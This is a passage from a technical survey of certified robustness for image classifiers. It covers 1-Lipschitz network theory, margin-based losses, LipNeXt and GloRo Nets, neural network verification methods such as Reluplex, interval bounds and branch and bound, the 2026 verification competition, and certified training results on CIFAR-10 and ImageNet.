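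GroupSort networks have the first property because a network can run two smaller networks side by side and sort their outputs. A single linear layer is enough for the second. However, the proof has a gap for certification in the ℓ2 norm, because it limits the later weight matrices by the sum of absolute values in each row, not by the spectral norm. Under a spectral limit the construction can fail, since stacking two matrices of spectral norm 1 can produce one with norm √2. Anil and colleagues found no function that GroupSort networks with spectral limits failed to approximate, but they left open whether one exists.

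These results seemed to rule out ReLU for 1-Lipschitz networks. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, proved that it works after all in residual layers of the form

x − τ Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b), with ‖W‖₂ ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ τ ≤ 2

With τ = 2, b = 0 and the single row W = (−1/√2, 1/√2), one such layer sorts any two numbers, larger one first. For the input (3, 5), Wx is √2, the ReLU leaves it unchanged, and the layer subtracts (−2, 2) from the input, which gives (5, 3). For (5, 3), Wx is negative, so the ReLU returns zero and the layer outputs (5, 3) again. The direct path that carries x past the ReLU preserves the part of the signal that a plain ReLU layer would delete.

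Since these networks can take maxima and minima, they can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with a single output on a compact region. Murari and colleagues also give a more concrete proof, which uses the fact that every continuous piecewise linear function is a maximum of minima of linear functions. If the function is 1-Lipschitz, each linear function has a slope of at most 1, so the network can compute them all and then use sorting to take the minima and maximum exactly.

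In this first result, the layer that prepares the input has no norm limit of its own. The theorem covers only networks that happen to be 1-Lipschitz as a whole, which nobody can tell by inspecting the weights. It doesn't apply to the networks used in practice, which do limit that layer. Murari and colleagues therefore designed a second family with explicit limits on every layer. For inputs of d numbers, these networks need a width of only d + 3. They carry a copy of the input through the network, compute one linear piece at a time, and use the three extra places for comparisons and a running maximum. This family can also approximate every scalar 1-Lipschitz function, though it may need very many layers.

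For classification, these theorems mean that a Lipschitz limit doesn't by itself force errors on well-separated data. Suppose every cat image in a collection is at least 0.8 away from every dog image. The function

f(x) = ½ (distance to the nearest dog − distance to the nearest cat)

is 1-Lipschitz, and it is at least 0.4 on every cat and at most −0.4 on every dog. It classifies the whole collection correctly with a certified radius of 0.4 or more, and a 1-Lipschitz network can come as close to it as we like. Of course, f has simply memorised the collection, so it may do badly on new images.

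The theory is less complete for more than two classes, because the theorems cover functions with one output and a classifier has one score per class. Approximating each score separately makes each one 1-Lipschitz, but two scores can then move by the full ‖δ‖₂ in opposite directions, which reduces the radius from M/√2 to M/2. As far as Brau and colleagues know, it is still an open question whether 1-Lipschitz networks can approximate all 1-Lipschitz functions with several outputs.

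The theorems also prove only that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them or that a network of practical size is enough. *Approximation and estimation with Lipschitz-constrained GroupSort2 networks* (2026) makes some progress on size by deriving how fast the approximation error falls for smooth functions in networks of MaxMin units with an explicit norm limit on every layer.

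## Training Lipschitz networks for large margins, and the results

Every image can have a valid certificate from a 1-Lipschitz network, but the certified radii may be too small to be useful. The certified radius is M/√2, where M is the margin, so an image with a margin of 0.01 gets a radius of 0.007. That covers a change of less than two brightness steps to a single pixel value. The usual test radius of 36/255 requires a margin of 0.20, 108/255 requires 0.60, and a radius of 1 requires 1.41.

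Large margins have to come from training, and in particular from the loss, because the Lipschitz constraint alone doesn't produce them. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Pay attention to your loss* that dividing an ordinary classifier's scores by its Lipschitz constant gives a 1-Lipschitz classifier that makes the same predictions and is exactly as easy to attack.

Ordinary classifiers train on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives the true class. An unconstrained network can lower this loss just by scaling up its scores, without moving the decision boundary. Béthune and colleagues prove that as the loss approaches zero in this way, the Lipschitz constant grows to infinity. In their test on MNIST, the spectral norm of the weights grew fivefold over 25 epochs while validation accuracy stayed at about 99%. A 1-Lipschitz network cannot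 scale up its scores this way. Its total margin across the training images is limited, and the choice of loss affects which images get larger margins.

### The hinge loss, the offset and the temperature

The simplest margin loss is the hinge loss:

max(0, √2 · L · ε − M)

M is the true class's score minus the highest other score, so it is negative for a misclassified image. The loss is zero once the network classifies the image correctly with a certified radius of ε. A larger margin doesn't reduce the loss further, so training concentrates on the images whose loss is still above zero.

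Prach (2025), in *Robust Image Classification with 1-Lipschitz Networks*, uses a smoother loss with two settings, an offset u and a temperature t:

t · CrossEntropy( softmax( (s − u·y) / t ), y )

Here s is the list of scores, and y is a list with 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. During training, the formula subtracts an offset u from the true class's score, so that score must beat the others by a margin of more than u to remain the highest. A common choice is u = √2 · L · ε. The temperature t determines how quickly the loss levels off once the margin exceeds u. Suppose there are ten classes, the nine wrong ones have equal scores, and the margin exceeds u by 0.5. At t = 1 the loss is still 1.87, and it falls almost as steeply as it does when the margin equals u. At t = 1/16 the loss is 0.0002, so the image has almost no further effect on training.

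The temperature also affects which images the network gets right. Suppose that a two-class network can give two training images margins of 0.3 each, or margins of 0.9 and −0.1. The average cross-entropy, without an offset, is as follows:

| Temperature | Margins 0.3 and 0.3 | Margins 0.9 and −0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.554 | 0.543 |
| 1/10 | 0.049 | 0.657 |

At a temperature of 1, the default in standard software, training favours the second option and misclassifies an image, while at 1/10 it favours the first. Béthune and colleagues show that at very high temperatures the loss becomes a straight line in the margin, so training maximises only the average margin. They prove that the resulting classifier can be little better than guessing even when the two classes don't overlap.

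*LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on CIFAR-10 by training one architecture with different Lipschitz limits L. Raising the limit from 1 to L is equivalent to lowering the temperature from 1 to 1/L, because both allow the softmax inputs to be L times as large.

| L | Equivalent temperature | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Under AutoAttack at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
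| 1 | 1 | 63.1% | 55.9% | 47.5% |
| 4 | 1/4 | 78.2% | 62.1% | 51.8% |
| 16 | 1/16 | 85.5% | 47.2% | 46.1% |
| 32 | 1/32 | 86.7% | 30.8% | 41.9% |
| 128 | 1/128 | 88.6% | 0.8% | 32.8% |

The default temperature of 1 is a poor choice, since L = 4 gives better results in every column. As L rises further, each additional point of clean accuracy comes with a larger loss of certified accuracy. Raising L from 16 to 128 gains three points of clean accuracy and loses 46 points of certified accuracy. The certificates also become less informative. The network with L = 128 still classified about a third of the images correctly under attacks of size 0.5, more than three times the radius at which it could certify almost none. Its true slope near most images is probably far below the permitted 128.

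Prach varied the offset and scaled the temperature in proportion. The target radius below is the ε for which the offset equals √2 · ε, and the network is a small one with AOL layers, which rescale the columns of each weight matrix:

| Target radius | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0625 | 79.8% | 45.3% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| 0.25 | 77.4% | 63.0% | 33.0% | 2.5% |
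| 1 | 70.4% | 62.6% | 47.9% | 22.2% |
| 4 | 59.8% | 55.5% | 46.5% | 30.8% |
| 16 | 48.2% | 45.2% | 39.4% | 28.6% |

At each test radius, the best network was trained for a larger radius. The best training target was 0.25 for a test radius of 36/255 (about 0.14), and 4 for a test radius of 1. A likely reason is that margins are smaller on new images than on training images. But with a target of 16, certified accuracy fell at every test radius.

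### An extra class for uncertified images

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, built the certificate into the classifier's output. Their networks, called GloRo Nets, have one more class than the dataset, "abstain". In the simplest notation, its score is

best score among the classes that did not win + √2 · L · ε

The network in the earlier example has L = 1 and scores "cat" at 2.1 and "dog" at 1.2. For ε = 0.5, the abstain score is 1.2 + 0.71 = 1.91, which is below 2.1, so the network outputs "cat". For ε = 1, the abstain score is 2.61, which is above 2.1, so the network abstains. The network therefore outputs a class only if its certificate is at least ε.

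Training uses ordinary cross-entropy over all the classes, including "abstain", which is never the correct answer, so an image adds to the loss if the network misclassifies it or cannot certify it. GloRo Nets do not need orthogonal layers. They compute L during training as the product of the layers' spectral norms, and because L appears in the abstain score, lowering the loss also lowers L. Leino and colleagues got better results from a variant modelled on TRADES. This variant measures instability with the Lipschitz bound, which never underestimates it, instead of with an attack, which may miss the worst case.

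If a GloRo Net assigns different classes to two inputs, those inputs are more than 2ε apart. Otherwise their midpoint would lie within ε of both, and the underlying classifier would have to give it both labels. By the same argument, if a classifier is robust at radius ε on a finite set of images, any two images with different labels are more than 2ε apart. For two classes, the distance-based function from the last section can then certify all of these images with one global constant. Limiting the slope across the whole input space therefore doesn't prevent them from being certified, even though only the slope near an image matters for its certificate. Leino and colleagues acknowledge that training may not find a function that certifies them all.

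Two later losses enlarge margins more selectively. EMMA, as Brau and colleagues describe it, adjusts the offset to each image's runner-up class, so the network needs a large margin only over that class. Logit annealing, which Lai and colleagues introduced with their block reflector layers, gives less weight to images whose margin is already well above the target, so the network can use its capacity on the many images that are not yet certified.

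### Whether the constraint or the loss limits accuracy

Béthune and colleagues attribute Lipschitz networks' reputation for low accuracy to the loss, rather than to the constraint that critics had blamed. The constraint limits how steep the scores are but not the shape of the decision boundary, because the signed distance to any boundary, however jagged, is a 1-Lipschitz function with that same boundary. To demonstrate this, they trained a 1-Lipschitz network on CIFAR-100 images with random labels until it had memorised 99.96% of the labels. With a well-chosen temperature or hinge margin, a small 1-Lipschitz network also reached 88.2% validation accuracy on CIFAR-10 without residual connections, batch normalisation or dropout.

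These results establish that a 1-Lipschitz network can be accurate, but they do not show that it can be accurate and have large certificates. The networks of Chiron and colleagues reached a similar clean accuracy only at L = 128, where they certified almost nothing. Béthune and colleagues found the same trade-off in their own experiments. They recommend controlling it with a loss called HKR, which for two classes is

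−M + α · max(0, m − M)

In this formula, M is the network's single score, with its sign reversed for one class so that correct answers are positive. With α = 0, training maximises the average margin, which gives the largest average certificate but possibly a poor classifier. As α grows, the hinge term dominates and accuracy improves.

Béthune and colleagues also prove that a 1-Lipschitz classifier that abstains when its margin is below m needs only a finite number of training images to generalise, whatever the size of the network. However, their bound on that number grows like (3/m)ⁿ for inputs of n values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the theorem is of little practical use for a dataset of 50,000 images.

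### LiST: letting calibration set the Lipschitz constant

Chiron and colleagues looked for a way to choose L without training a separate network for every value. Their method, LiST, relies on calibration. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The standard correction for a badly calibrated network is to divide its scores by a number T, fitted on held-out images after training. T is above 1 for an overconfident network and below 1 for an underconfident one. This correction, like any rescaling of the scores, does not change any certified radius.

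LiST applies the correction during training. After each epoch, it fits T on held-out images and sets

L ← L / T

If L is 40 and T is 1.25, the new limit is 32. The limit tightens when the network is overconfident and loosens when it is underconfident, until T settles at 1. On CIFAR-10, runs that started with L between 0.01 and 10 all ended with L at about 35, within 3% of one another. The method then fixes L and adds the held-out images to the training set for a final round, which raised accuracy by at most about half a percentage point.

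The resulting network had 86.6% clean accuracy, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by 0.8 points on average. Its certified accuracy at 36/255 was only 34.5%, and an ablation with the same L gave 25.8%, so this figure seems sensitive to training details. Choosing L by calibration evidently does not give a good L for certification. Adding an offset of 3 to the loss raised certified accuracy to 63.1% and lowered clean accuracy to 76.9%. The network with a fixed L of 4 had nearly the same two accuracies, but its calibration error was 13.5 points, compared with 1.2 for LiST. The benefit of LiST is reliable confidence estimates, with little change in robustness.

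### Five years of results on CIFAR-10

The table below shows results that Hu and colleagues collected for networks trained without generated data. Lai and colleagues built BRONet from block reflectors. LiResNet is an earlier residual network, published with the EMMA loss.

| Network | Year | Weights (millions) | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 2021 | 21 | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
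| AOL | 2022 | 136 | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| SLL | 2023 | 236 | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| LiResNet | 2024 | 83 | 81.0% | 69.8% | 56.3% | 42.9% |
| BRONet | 2025 | 68 | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt, small | 2026 | 64 | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt, large | 2026 | 256 | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |

Certified accuracy at 36/255 rose by almost 12 points in five years, and clean accuracy by more than 10. (Prach lists the Cayley network at 59.2%, which would make the gain slightly larger.) At 108/255, the 2022 AOL network is still the best in the table, though its clean accuracy is 13 points below the large LipNeXt's.

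The loss explains much of AOL's lead at large radii. Prach trained the AOL network for a target radius of 1 and attributes its strength at large radii partly to this choice. In the offset experiment above, changing the target from 0.25 to 1 raised the small AOL network's certified accuracy at 108/255 from 33.0% to 47.9%. This gain is about as large as the difference between the best and worst networks in this column. A ranking at a single radius therefore reflects training targets as well as layers.

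The formula for the layers may matter less than researchers' attention to it suggests. Lai and colleagues compared seven kinds of Lipschitz layer or penalty in networks trained with added generated images, and the networks scored between 76.4% and 78.3% at 36/255. The Cayley version reached 77.7%, 0.6 points below block reflectors, although the original Cayley network is nine points behind BRONet in the table. Most of that nine-point gap must come from the rest of the network and how it was trained.

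### How LipNeXt works

Hu and colleagues designed LipNeXt to remove the costs that had kept Lipschitz networks small. Apart from its input and output stages, the network is a stack of identical blocks, typically 32. Each block takes a grid of pixels with many channels and performs five steps:

1. Add a learned number to each position, the same for all channels, so that later steps can tell positions apart.
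2. Multiply the channels at every position by an orthogonal matrix R.
3. Shift one sixteenth of the channels one pixel to the left, and the same share right, up and down. Leave the other three quarters in place.
4. Multiply by Rᵀ, then by a second orthogonal matrix Q, and add a constant to each channel.
5. Replace three quarters of the channels with their absolute values.

As a formula, with S for the shift and σ for the last step, a block computes

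σ( Q Rᵀ S( R(X + p) ) + b )

The shift keeps R and Rᵀ from cancelling out, and they let each block shift a different mixture of channels. Unlike ReLU, the absolute value doesn't weaken the gradient. Applied to half the channels, it is equivalent to MaxMin, apart from a rotation before and after. After the last block, the network takes the ℓ2 length of each channel over the whole image, which is also 1-Lipschitz.

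The shifts replace convolutions that filter each channel separately. By the theorem in the last section, such a convolution preserves lengths only if its kernel has a single nonzero entry. To see why for a row of pixels, suppose a kernel has more than one nonzero entry, and the first and last are a and b, d pixels apart. Two inputs that each have one bright pixel, with the bright pixels d apart, are perpendicular, and a linear map that preserves lengths must keep them perpendicular. But their outputs are two copies of the kernel that overlap at only one pixel, so the outputs' inner product is ab, which isn't zero, and the convolution doesn't preserve lengths.

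This argument requires an image large enough that the two copies don't wrap around the edge and meet again. On a row of three pixels, the kernel (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) also preserves lengths. Hu and colleagues overlook this exception when they state the theorem, but it makes no difference for small kernels on images of normal size.

In experiments on CIFAR-10, removing the shifts reduced certified accuracy at 36/255 from 73.2% to 53.6%, because the blocks could no longer combine information from neighbouring pixels. Shifting every channel also reduced accuracy, to 67.4%, perhaps because no channel then keeps a record of where a feature was. The other choices mattered much less. Using MaxMin instead of the absolute value gave 72.7%, and leaving out the learned position numbers gave 72.1%.

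The optimiser keeps R and Q orthogonal with the manifold steps from the last section, which multiply them by the exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix A. The size of A decides how much of the series to compute. With ‖A‖ for the square root of the sum of A's squared entries, the rule is:

| Size of A | Approximation of exp(A) |
|---|---|
| ‖A‖ < 0.05 | I + A + A²/2 |
| 0.05 ≤ ‖A‖ < 0.25 | the same, plus A³/6 |
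| 0.25 ≤ ‖A‖ < 1 | the same, plus A⁴/24 |
| ‖A‖ ≥ 1 | the full exponential |

Hu and colleagues stabilise training by resetting the singular values after every epoch and by adapting Lookahead, an existing optimiser that periodically moves the weights back to halfway between their current and earlier values. The average of two orthogonal matrices isn't generally orthogonal, so they add up the recent updates A, halve the sum and multiply the earlier matrix by the exponential of the result. Removing either stabiliser lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 by 0.5 to 1.6 points, depending on the radius.

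Training LipNeXt consists almost entirely of ordinary matrix multiplications, which modern chips do fast in bfloat16, a format with only two or three significant digits. BRONet's Fourier transforms need complex numbers at higher precision. On eight H100 chips, a LipNeXt with a billion weights took 8.9 minutes per epoch on ImageNet, while a BRONet with 86 million took 10.5. However, low precision is a drawback for certification, because the certificate formula assumes exact numbers. Brau and colleagues warn that whether LipNeXt's Lipschitz constant is valid depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline.

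### ImageNet and the effect of size

Lipschitz networks had been weakest on ImageNet. Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for the two test radii, each with a maximum training radius 1.5 times its test radius. None of the results below used generated data.

| Network | Weights | Clean (trained for 36/255) | Certified at 36/255 | Clean (trained for 1) | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
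| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3% | 37.6% | not reported | not reported |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

At the larger radius, clean accuracy was more than double LiResNet's, and certified accuracy was eight points higher. Nearly half of the two-billion-weight network's correct answers still lack a certificate at that radius. At 36/255 the improvement is smaller, and BRONet with generated data had already reached 40.7%.

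To study size more systematically, Hu and colleagues trained networks on 400 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and certified them at a radius of 1. They first kept the depth at 32 blocks and varied the width, which is the number of channels:

| Width | Clean accuracy | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 40.5% | 22.9% |
| 1,456 | 43.5% | 24.5% |
| 2,048 | 45.8% | 26.2% |
| 2,896 | 48.5% | 28.2% |
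| 4,096 | 51.7% | 30.0% |

The number of weights grows with the square of the width, so each row has about twice as many as the one above. Every doubling added between 1.6 and 2.0 points of certified accuracy, with no sign of levelling off up to a billion weights. Extra depth helped less: at a width of 2,048, going from 8 to 32 blocks raised certified accuracy from 22.4% to 26.2%, but 64 blocks gave 26.9% and 128 gave 26.8%. When Hu and colleagues fixed the total at a billion weights and varied depth and width, 32 blocks gave the best result.

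On CIFAR-10, the larger LipNeXt had higher certified accuracy than the smaller one at 36/255 but lower at 72/255 and 108/255. When Hu and colleagues enlarged the network further, certified accuracy fell even as clean accuracy kept rising. They attribute this to robust overfitting on a small dataset.

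## Two other formal routes: bounding a network's outputs and voting over noise

The certificates in the last two sections require networks with special layers. Verifiers work on ordinary ReLU networks that are already trained, and they bound the scores that such a network can produce anywhere in the ε-ball. Randomized smoothing requires even less, because it uses the network only as a black box. It classifies many noisy copies of the image and calculates a radius from how lopsided the vote is.

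### Why exact verification is hard

Each ReLU in a network is either active, passing a positive input through unchanged, or inactive, outputting zero for a negative input. If every ReLU keeps the same state throughout the ε-ball, the network is linear there, and finding its lowest margin is easy. Unstable ReLUs, whose inputs are positive at some points of the ball and negative at others, make this difficult. With n unstable ReLUs, there are up to 2ⁿ combinations of states, and a naive verifier solves a separate linear problem for each one.

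Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that deciding such questions for ReLU networks is NP-complete. A counterexample is therefore quick to check by running the network on it. NP-completeness also means that a verifier that was fast on every network would give a fast way to solve every other problem in the class NP. One of these is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false for a list of variables satisfies a list of conditions with three variables each.

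It is not hard to see how a network can encode 3-SAT. Take the condition "a or b or not c", and write 1 for true and 0 for false. The unit

ReLU(c − a − b)

outputs 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. A network can compute one such unit per condition and subtract them all from 1. The result reaches 1 only if every condition holds. Two more ReLUs per variable detect inputs that lie strictly between 0 and 1, so that an attacker can't cheat with half-true values. One hidden layer is enough. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a set of test networks of this kind, which is useful because the right answer is known in advance.

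NP-completeness doesn't imply that verification must take exponential time, though people often conclude that it does. They usually justified that conclusion with the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT needs time exponential in the number of variables n. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm whose running time, according to Aaronson (2026), grows roughly like exp(n/√log n). Lance Fortnow discusses the result in "The Exponential Time Refutation" on the blog Computational Complexity (2026). The new algorithm is still far slower than polynomial time, and translating a verification problem into 3-SAT can enlarge it greatly, so verifiers don't directly become faster. Whether a polynomial-time method exists for all ReLU networks depends on whether P equals NP, which remains open.

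### Repairing ReLUs before splitting them

Reluplex, the verifier of Katz and colleagues, avoids most of the 2ⁿ cases by setting a ReLU's state only when necessary. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for systems of linear constraints. The simplex method starts from values that violate some of the constraints and corrects the violations one at a time. Reluplex also allows a ReLU's output to be temporarily inconsistent with its input, and corrects these inconsistencies in the same way.

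Take a network that computes |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and ask whether any input between 0 and 1 gives an output between 0.5 and 1:

1. Start with every value at 0. The output is too low, so raise it to 0.5.
2. The output must equal the sum of the two ReLUs, so raise the first ReLU's output to 0.5. Its input is still 0, which breaks the ReLU rule.
3. Raise that input to 0.5.
4. The input of the first ReLU is x itself, so x becomes 0.5, and the input of the second becomes −0.5. The second ReLU's output is 0, as it should be.

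Every constraint now holds, so x = 0.5 is a solution, found without guessing which ReLU is active. Reluplex splits a ReLU into its two cases only after five repairs to it have failed. Splitting about 10% of the ReLUs often determined the state of all the others.

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on networks that advise unmanned aircraft how to avoid a collision. Each network had only 300 ReLUs, while an image classifier can easily have a thousand times as many. Reluplex solved eight simple problems in at most 93 seconds each, while the commercial solver Gurobi solved three and timed out on the rest after four hours. Proving a harder property for 41 of the networks took Reluplex about 110 hours and 1.5 million splits, and it timed out on another four.

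### Interval bounds on a two-neuron layer

Interval bound propagation (IBP) needs less computation than exact methods, but its bounds on the network's outputs may be wider than the true range. It keeps a lower and an upper bound for every value the network computes. To get the lowest possible value of a weighted sum, it uses the lower bound of each input with a positive weight and the upper bound of each input with a negative weight. It swaps these bounds to get the highest value. It applies each ReLU directly to both bounds. The whole calculation takes about as much work as running the network twice.

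Here is a layer with two neurons, followed by the margin of the correct class:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂),  h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),  M = h₁ − 2h₂ − 0.5

At the input (0.5, 0.5), h₁ is 1, h₂ is 0 and the margin is 0.5. With an ℓ∞ limit of ε = 0.1, the intervals are:

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| x₁ + x₂ | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| x₁ − x₂ | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| h₁ | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| h₂ | 0 | 0.2 |
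| M | −0.1 | 0.7 |

The lower bound on the margin is negative, so IBP can't certify this input, even though the network is robust here. The lowest margin anywhere in the ball is 0.1, at the corner (0.6, 0.4), where h₁ is 1.0 and h₂ is 0.2. IBP's bound of −0.1 comes from combining h₁ = 0.8 with h₂ = 0.2. The first value requires both inputs to be 0.4, and the second requires x₁ to be 0.6. No input produces both, but the intervals don't record which values can occur together. IBP certifies a radius of 0.083 for this network, but the true radius is 0.125.

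An attack on the same network can err in the other direction, by overestimating the smallest margin. If PGD starts where x₂ is larger than x₁, the second ReLU is inactive, and PGD follows the slope by lowering both inputs. It ends at (0.4, 0.4), where the margin is 0.3, and no slope leads it to the corner where the margin is 0.1.

Interval bounds get looser with depth. Suppose a layer computes (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2, and ignore the ReLUs. This matrix is orthogonal, and applying it twice returns the original input. But each application makes the intervals √2 times as wide, so they are twice as wide as the true range after two layers and about a thousand times as wide after twenty. Orthogonal layers are ideal for Lipschitz bounds but very bad for interval bounds. Because the two kinds of proof work best with different weights, a network trained for one will usually get poor bounds from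 the other.

### Straight lines and case splits

Linear relaxation keeps more of the information that intervals throw away. Active and inactive ReLUs are already linear, so only the unstable ones need an approximation. Han and Kim (2025), in *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, give the usual formulas. If the input z of a ReLU ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

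for any α between 0 and 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, and the lower line passes through zero.

In the example, x₁ − x₂ runs from −0.2 to 0.2, so h₂ ≤ 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.1. The first ReLU is always active, so h₁ = x₁ + x₂. Substituting both into the margin gives

M ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) − 0.2 − 0.5 = 2x₂ − 0.7

Since x₂ is at least 0.4, the margin is at least 0.1, which proves that the input is robust. The bound improved because x₁ cancelled out, which can happen only if the method carries expressions in x₁ and x₂ through the network instead of plain numbers. The relaxation happens to be exact here, but in deep networks the gaps between the lines and the ReLUs add up, and the verifier often returns "unknown".

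Branch and bound then turns the incomplete method into a complete one. It picks an unstable ReLU, treats its two states as separate cases and bounds each case again:

- If x₁ ≤ x₂, then h₂ is 0 and the margin is at least 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3.
- If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₂ = x₁ − x₂ and the margin is 3x₂ − x₁ − 0.5, which is at least 1.2 − 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1.

Both cases are positive, so the proof is complete. If a case remains undecided, the verifier splits another ReLU within it. With ε = 0.15, the second case would give −0.1 at the point (0.65, 0.35), which is a real counterexample. In principle, branch and bound always reaches a proof or a counterexample, but the number of cases can double with every split.

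The strongest current verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines these ideas and runs on GPUs. It adjusts the slopes α of the lower lines by gradient ascent to tighten the bound, includes the conditions from each split in the same calculation, and adds constraints that rule out impossible combinations of states.

### What verifiers could do in 2026

An annual competition compares verifiers on machines of equal cost, with a time limit for each problem. Each team chooses whether to use a machine with a graphics chip. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each of the 24 sets of problems in the main track scores 100. In July 2026 α,β-CROWN won with 2,344.0 of a possible 2,400 points. Vibecheck came second with 2,278.6, ahead of PyRAT with 1,813.6. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had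 produced Vibecheck in two months by directing the coding tool Claude Code, while α,β-CROWN had many years of research behind it.

α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. A deliberately simple entry, which ran a PGD attack and then linear bounds without any splitting, found 1,007 counterexamples but only 544 proofs. Ordinary attacks were therefore enough to find most of the counterexamples. The proofs are what required branch and bound. (Even the winner gave one incorrect answer, and a few tools gave dozens.)

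The problems extend well beyond small classifiers. The winner proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million weights, though some of these properties let an attacker change only a single pixel. On two small vision transformers with about 70,000 weights each, it proved 123 of 200 properties at an ℓ∞ limit of 1/255. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200, but the organisers had removed the images with known counterexamples from that test, so it was unlikely to reveal false proofs. These transformers are tiny and the limit is only one brightness step, but Lipschitz methods have no comparable certificates for transformers.

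A verifier also works without retraining or redesigning the network. It can find an input that breaks a property or prove that none exists, and it can check properties other than robustness, such as that an output never decreases when an input rises. Lipschitz certificates offer none of these advantages, but they are faster, since a Lipschitz network needs only one forward pass per image, while the competition allows verifiers seconds or minutes.

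### Training networks that a verifier can handle

Verifiers fail on most large networks trained with ordinary or adversarial methods because too many of the ReLUs are unstable. Certified training produces networks whose robustness is easier to prove. It minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss, whereas adversarial training minimises a lower bound. To compute the upper bound, it applies cross-entropy to IBP's lower bound on the true class's score and its upper bounds on the other classes' scores.

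*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports from earlier work that the crude intervals of IBP work better for training than linear relaxations, even though the relaxations give tighter bounds. This is probably because tighter relaxations give a loss with jumps and awkward slopes, which gradient descent handles badly. A network trained on intervals also learns weights for which the intervals are fairly tight, so their looseness on an ordinary network is a poor guide to their looseness after training.

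Pure IBP training does have a drawback. It penalises the network for output combinations that can't occur, and this costs a lot of clean accuracy. Recent methods therefore mix interval bounds with attacks:

- SABR uses an attack to find a harmful point and then propagates intervals over a small box around that point, inside the ε-ball.
- MTL-IBP computes both losses over the full ball and takes a weighted average, α · (interval loss) + (1 − α) · (attack loss).

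In the two-neuron example, suppose the loss is ln(1 + e^(−M)), the attack finds the worst corner, and SABR's box is 0.4 times as wide as the ball. The box then covers x₁ from 0.52 to 0.60 and x₂ from 0.40 to 0.48.

| Training method | Margin used | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.50 | 0.474 |
| Adversarial training | 0.10 | 0.644 |
| MTL-IBP with α = 0.25 | 0.10 and −0.10 | 0.669 |
| SABR | 0.02 | 0.683 |
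| IBP | −0.10 | 0.744 |

The two mixed losses lie between the attack loss and the interval loss. Neither is always an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so training with them does not prove that the network is robust. The guarantee comes from a complete verifier, which checks each test image after training.

AD-CERT, the method of Melis and colleagues, changes the attack half of the mixture. They first train a teacher network adversarially. They then train a second network with the same layers to give an attacked image the same class probabilities that the teacher gives the original, and add an IBP loss with a small weight. The teacher's probabilities are softer targets than the labels, which push the margin up without limit. If the teacher gives "cat" 80% and "dog" 10%, the second network needs a score difference of only ln 8, about 2.1, to match. When Melis and colleagues lowered the weight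 of the IBP loss step by step from 0.05 to 0.0005, clean accuracy rose throughout, while certified accuracy rose at first and then dropped steeply.

### Results on CIFAR-10

The table shows the clean and certified accuracies that Melis and colleagues collected for two ℓ∞ limits. The figures for IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP come from CTBench, a 2025 benchmark that reimplemented the main methods in one library and tuned them systematically. CC-DIST is another method that uses a teacher, but it matches the teacher's internal features instead of its probabilities. SortNet is a 1-Lipschitz network for the ℓ∞ norm.

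| Method | Clean (2/255) | Certified at 2/255 | Clean (8/255) | Certified at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.5% | 56.0% | 48.5% | 35.3% |
| SABR | 77.9% | 63.6% | 52.7% | 35.3% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8% | 64.4% | 54.3% | 35.4% |
| CC-DIST | 81.6% | 64.6% | 55.1% | 35.5% |
| AD-CERT | 79.2% | 65.1% | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| SortNet | 67.7% | 56.9% | 54.8% | 40.4% |

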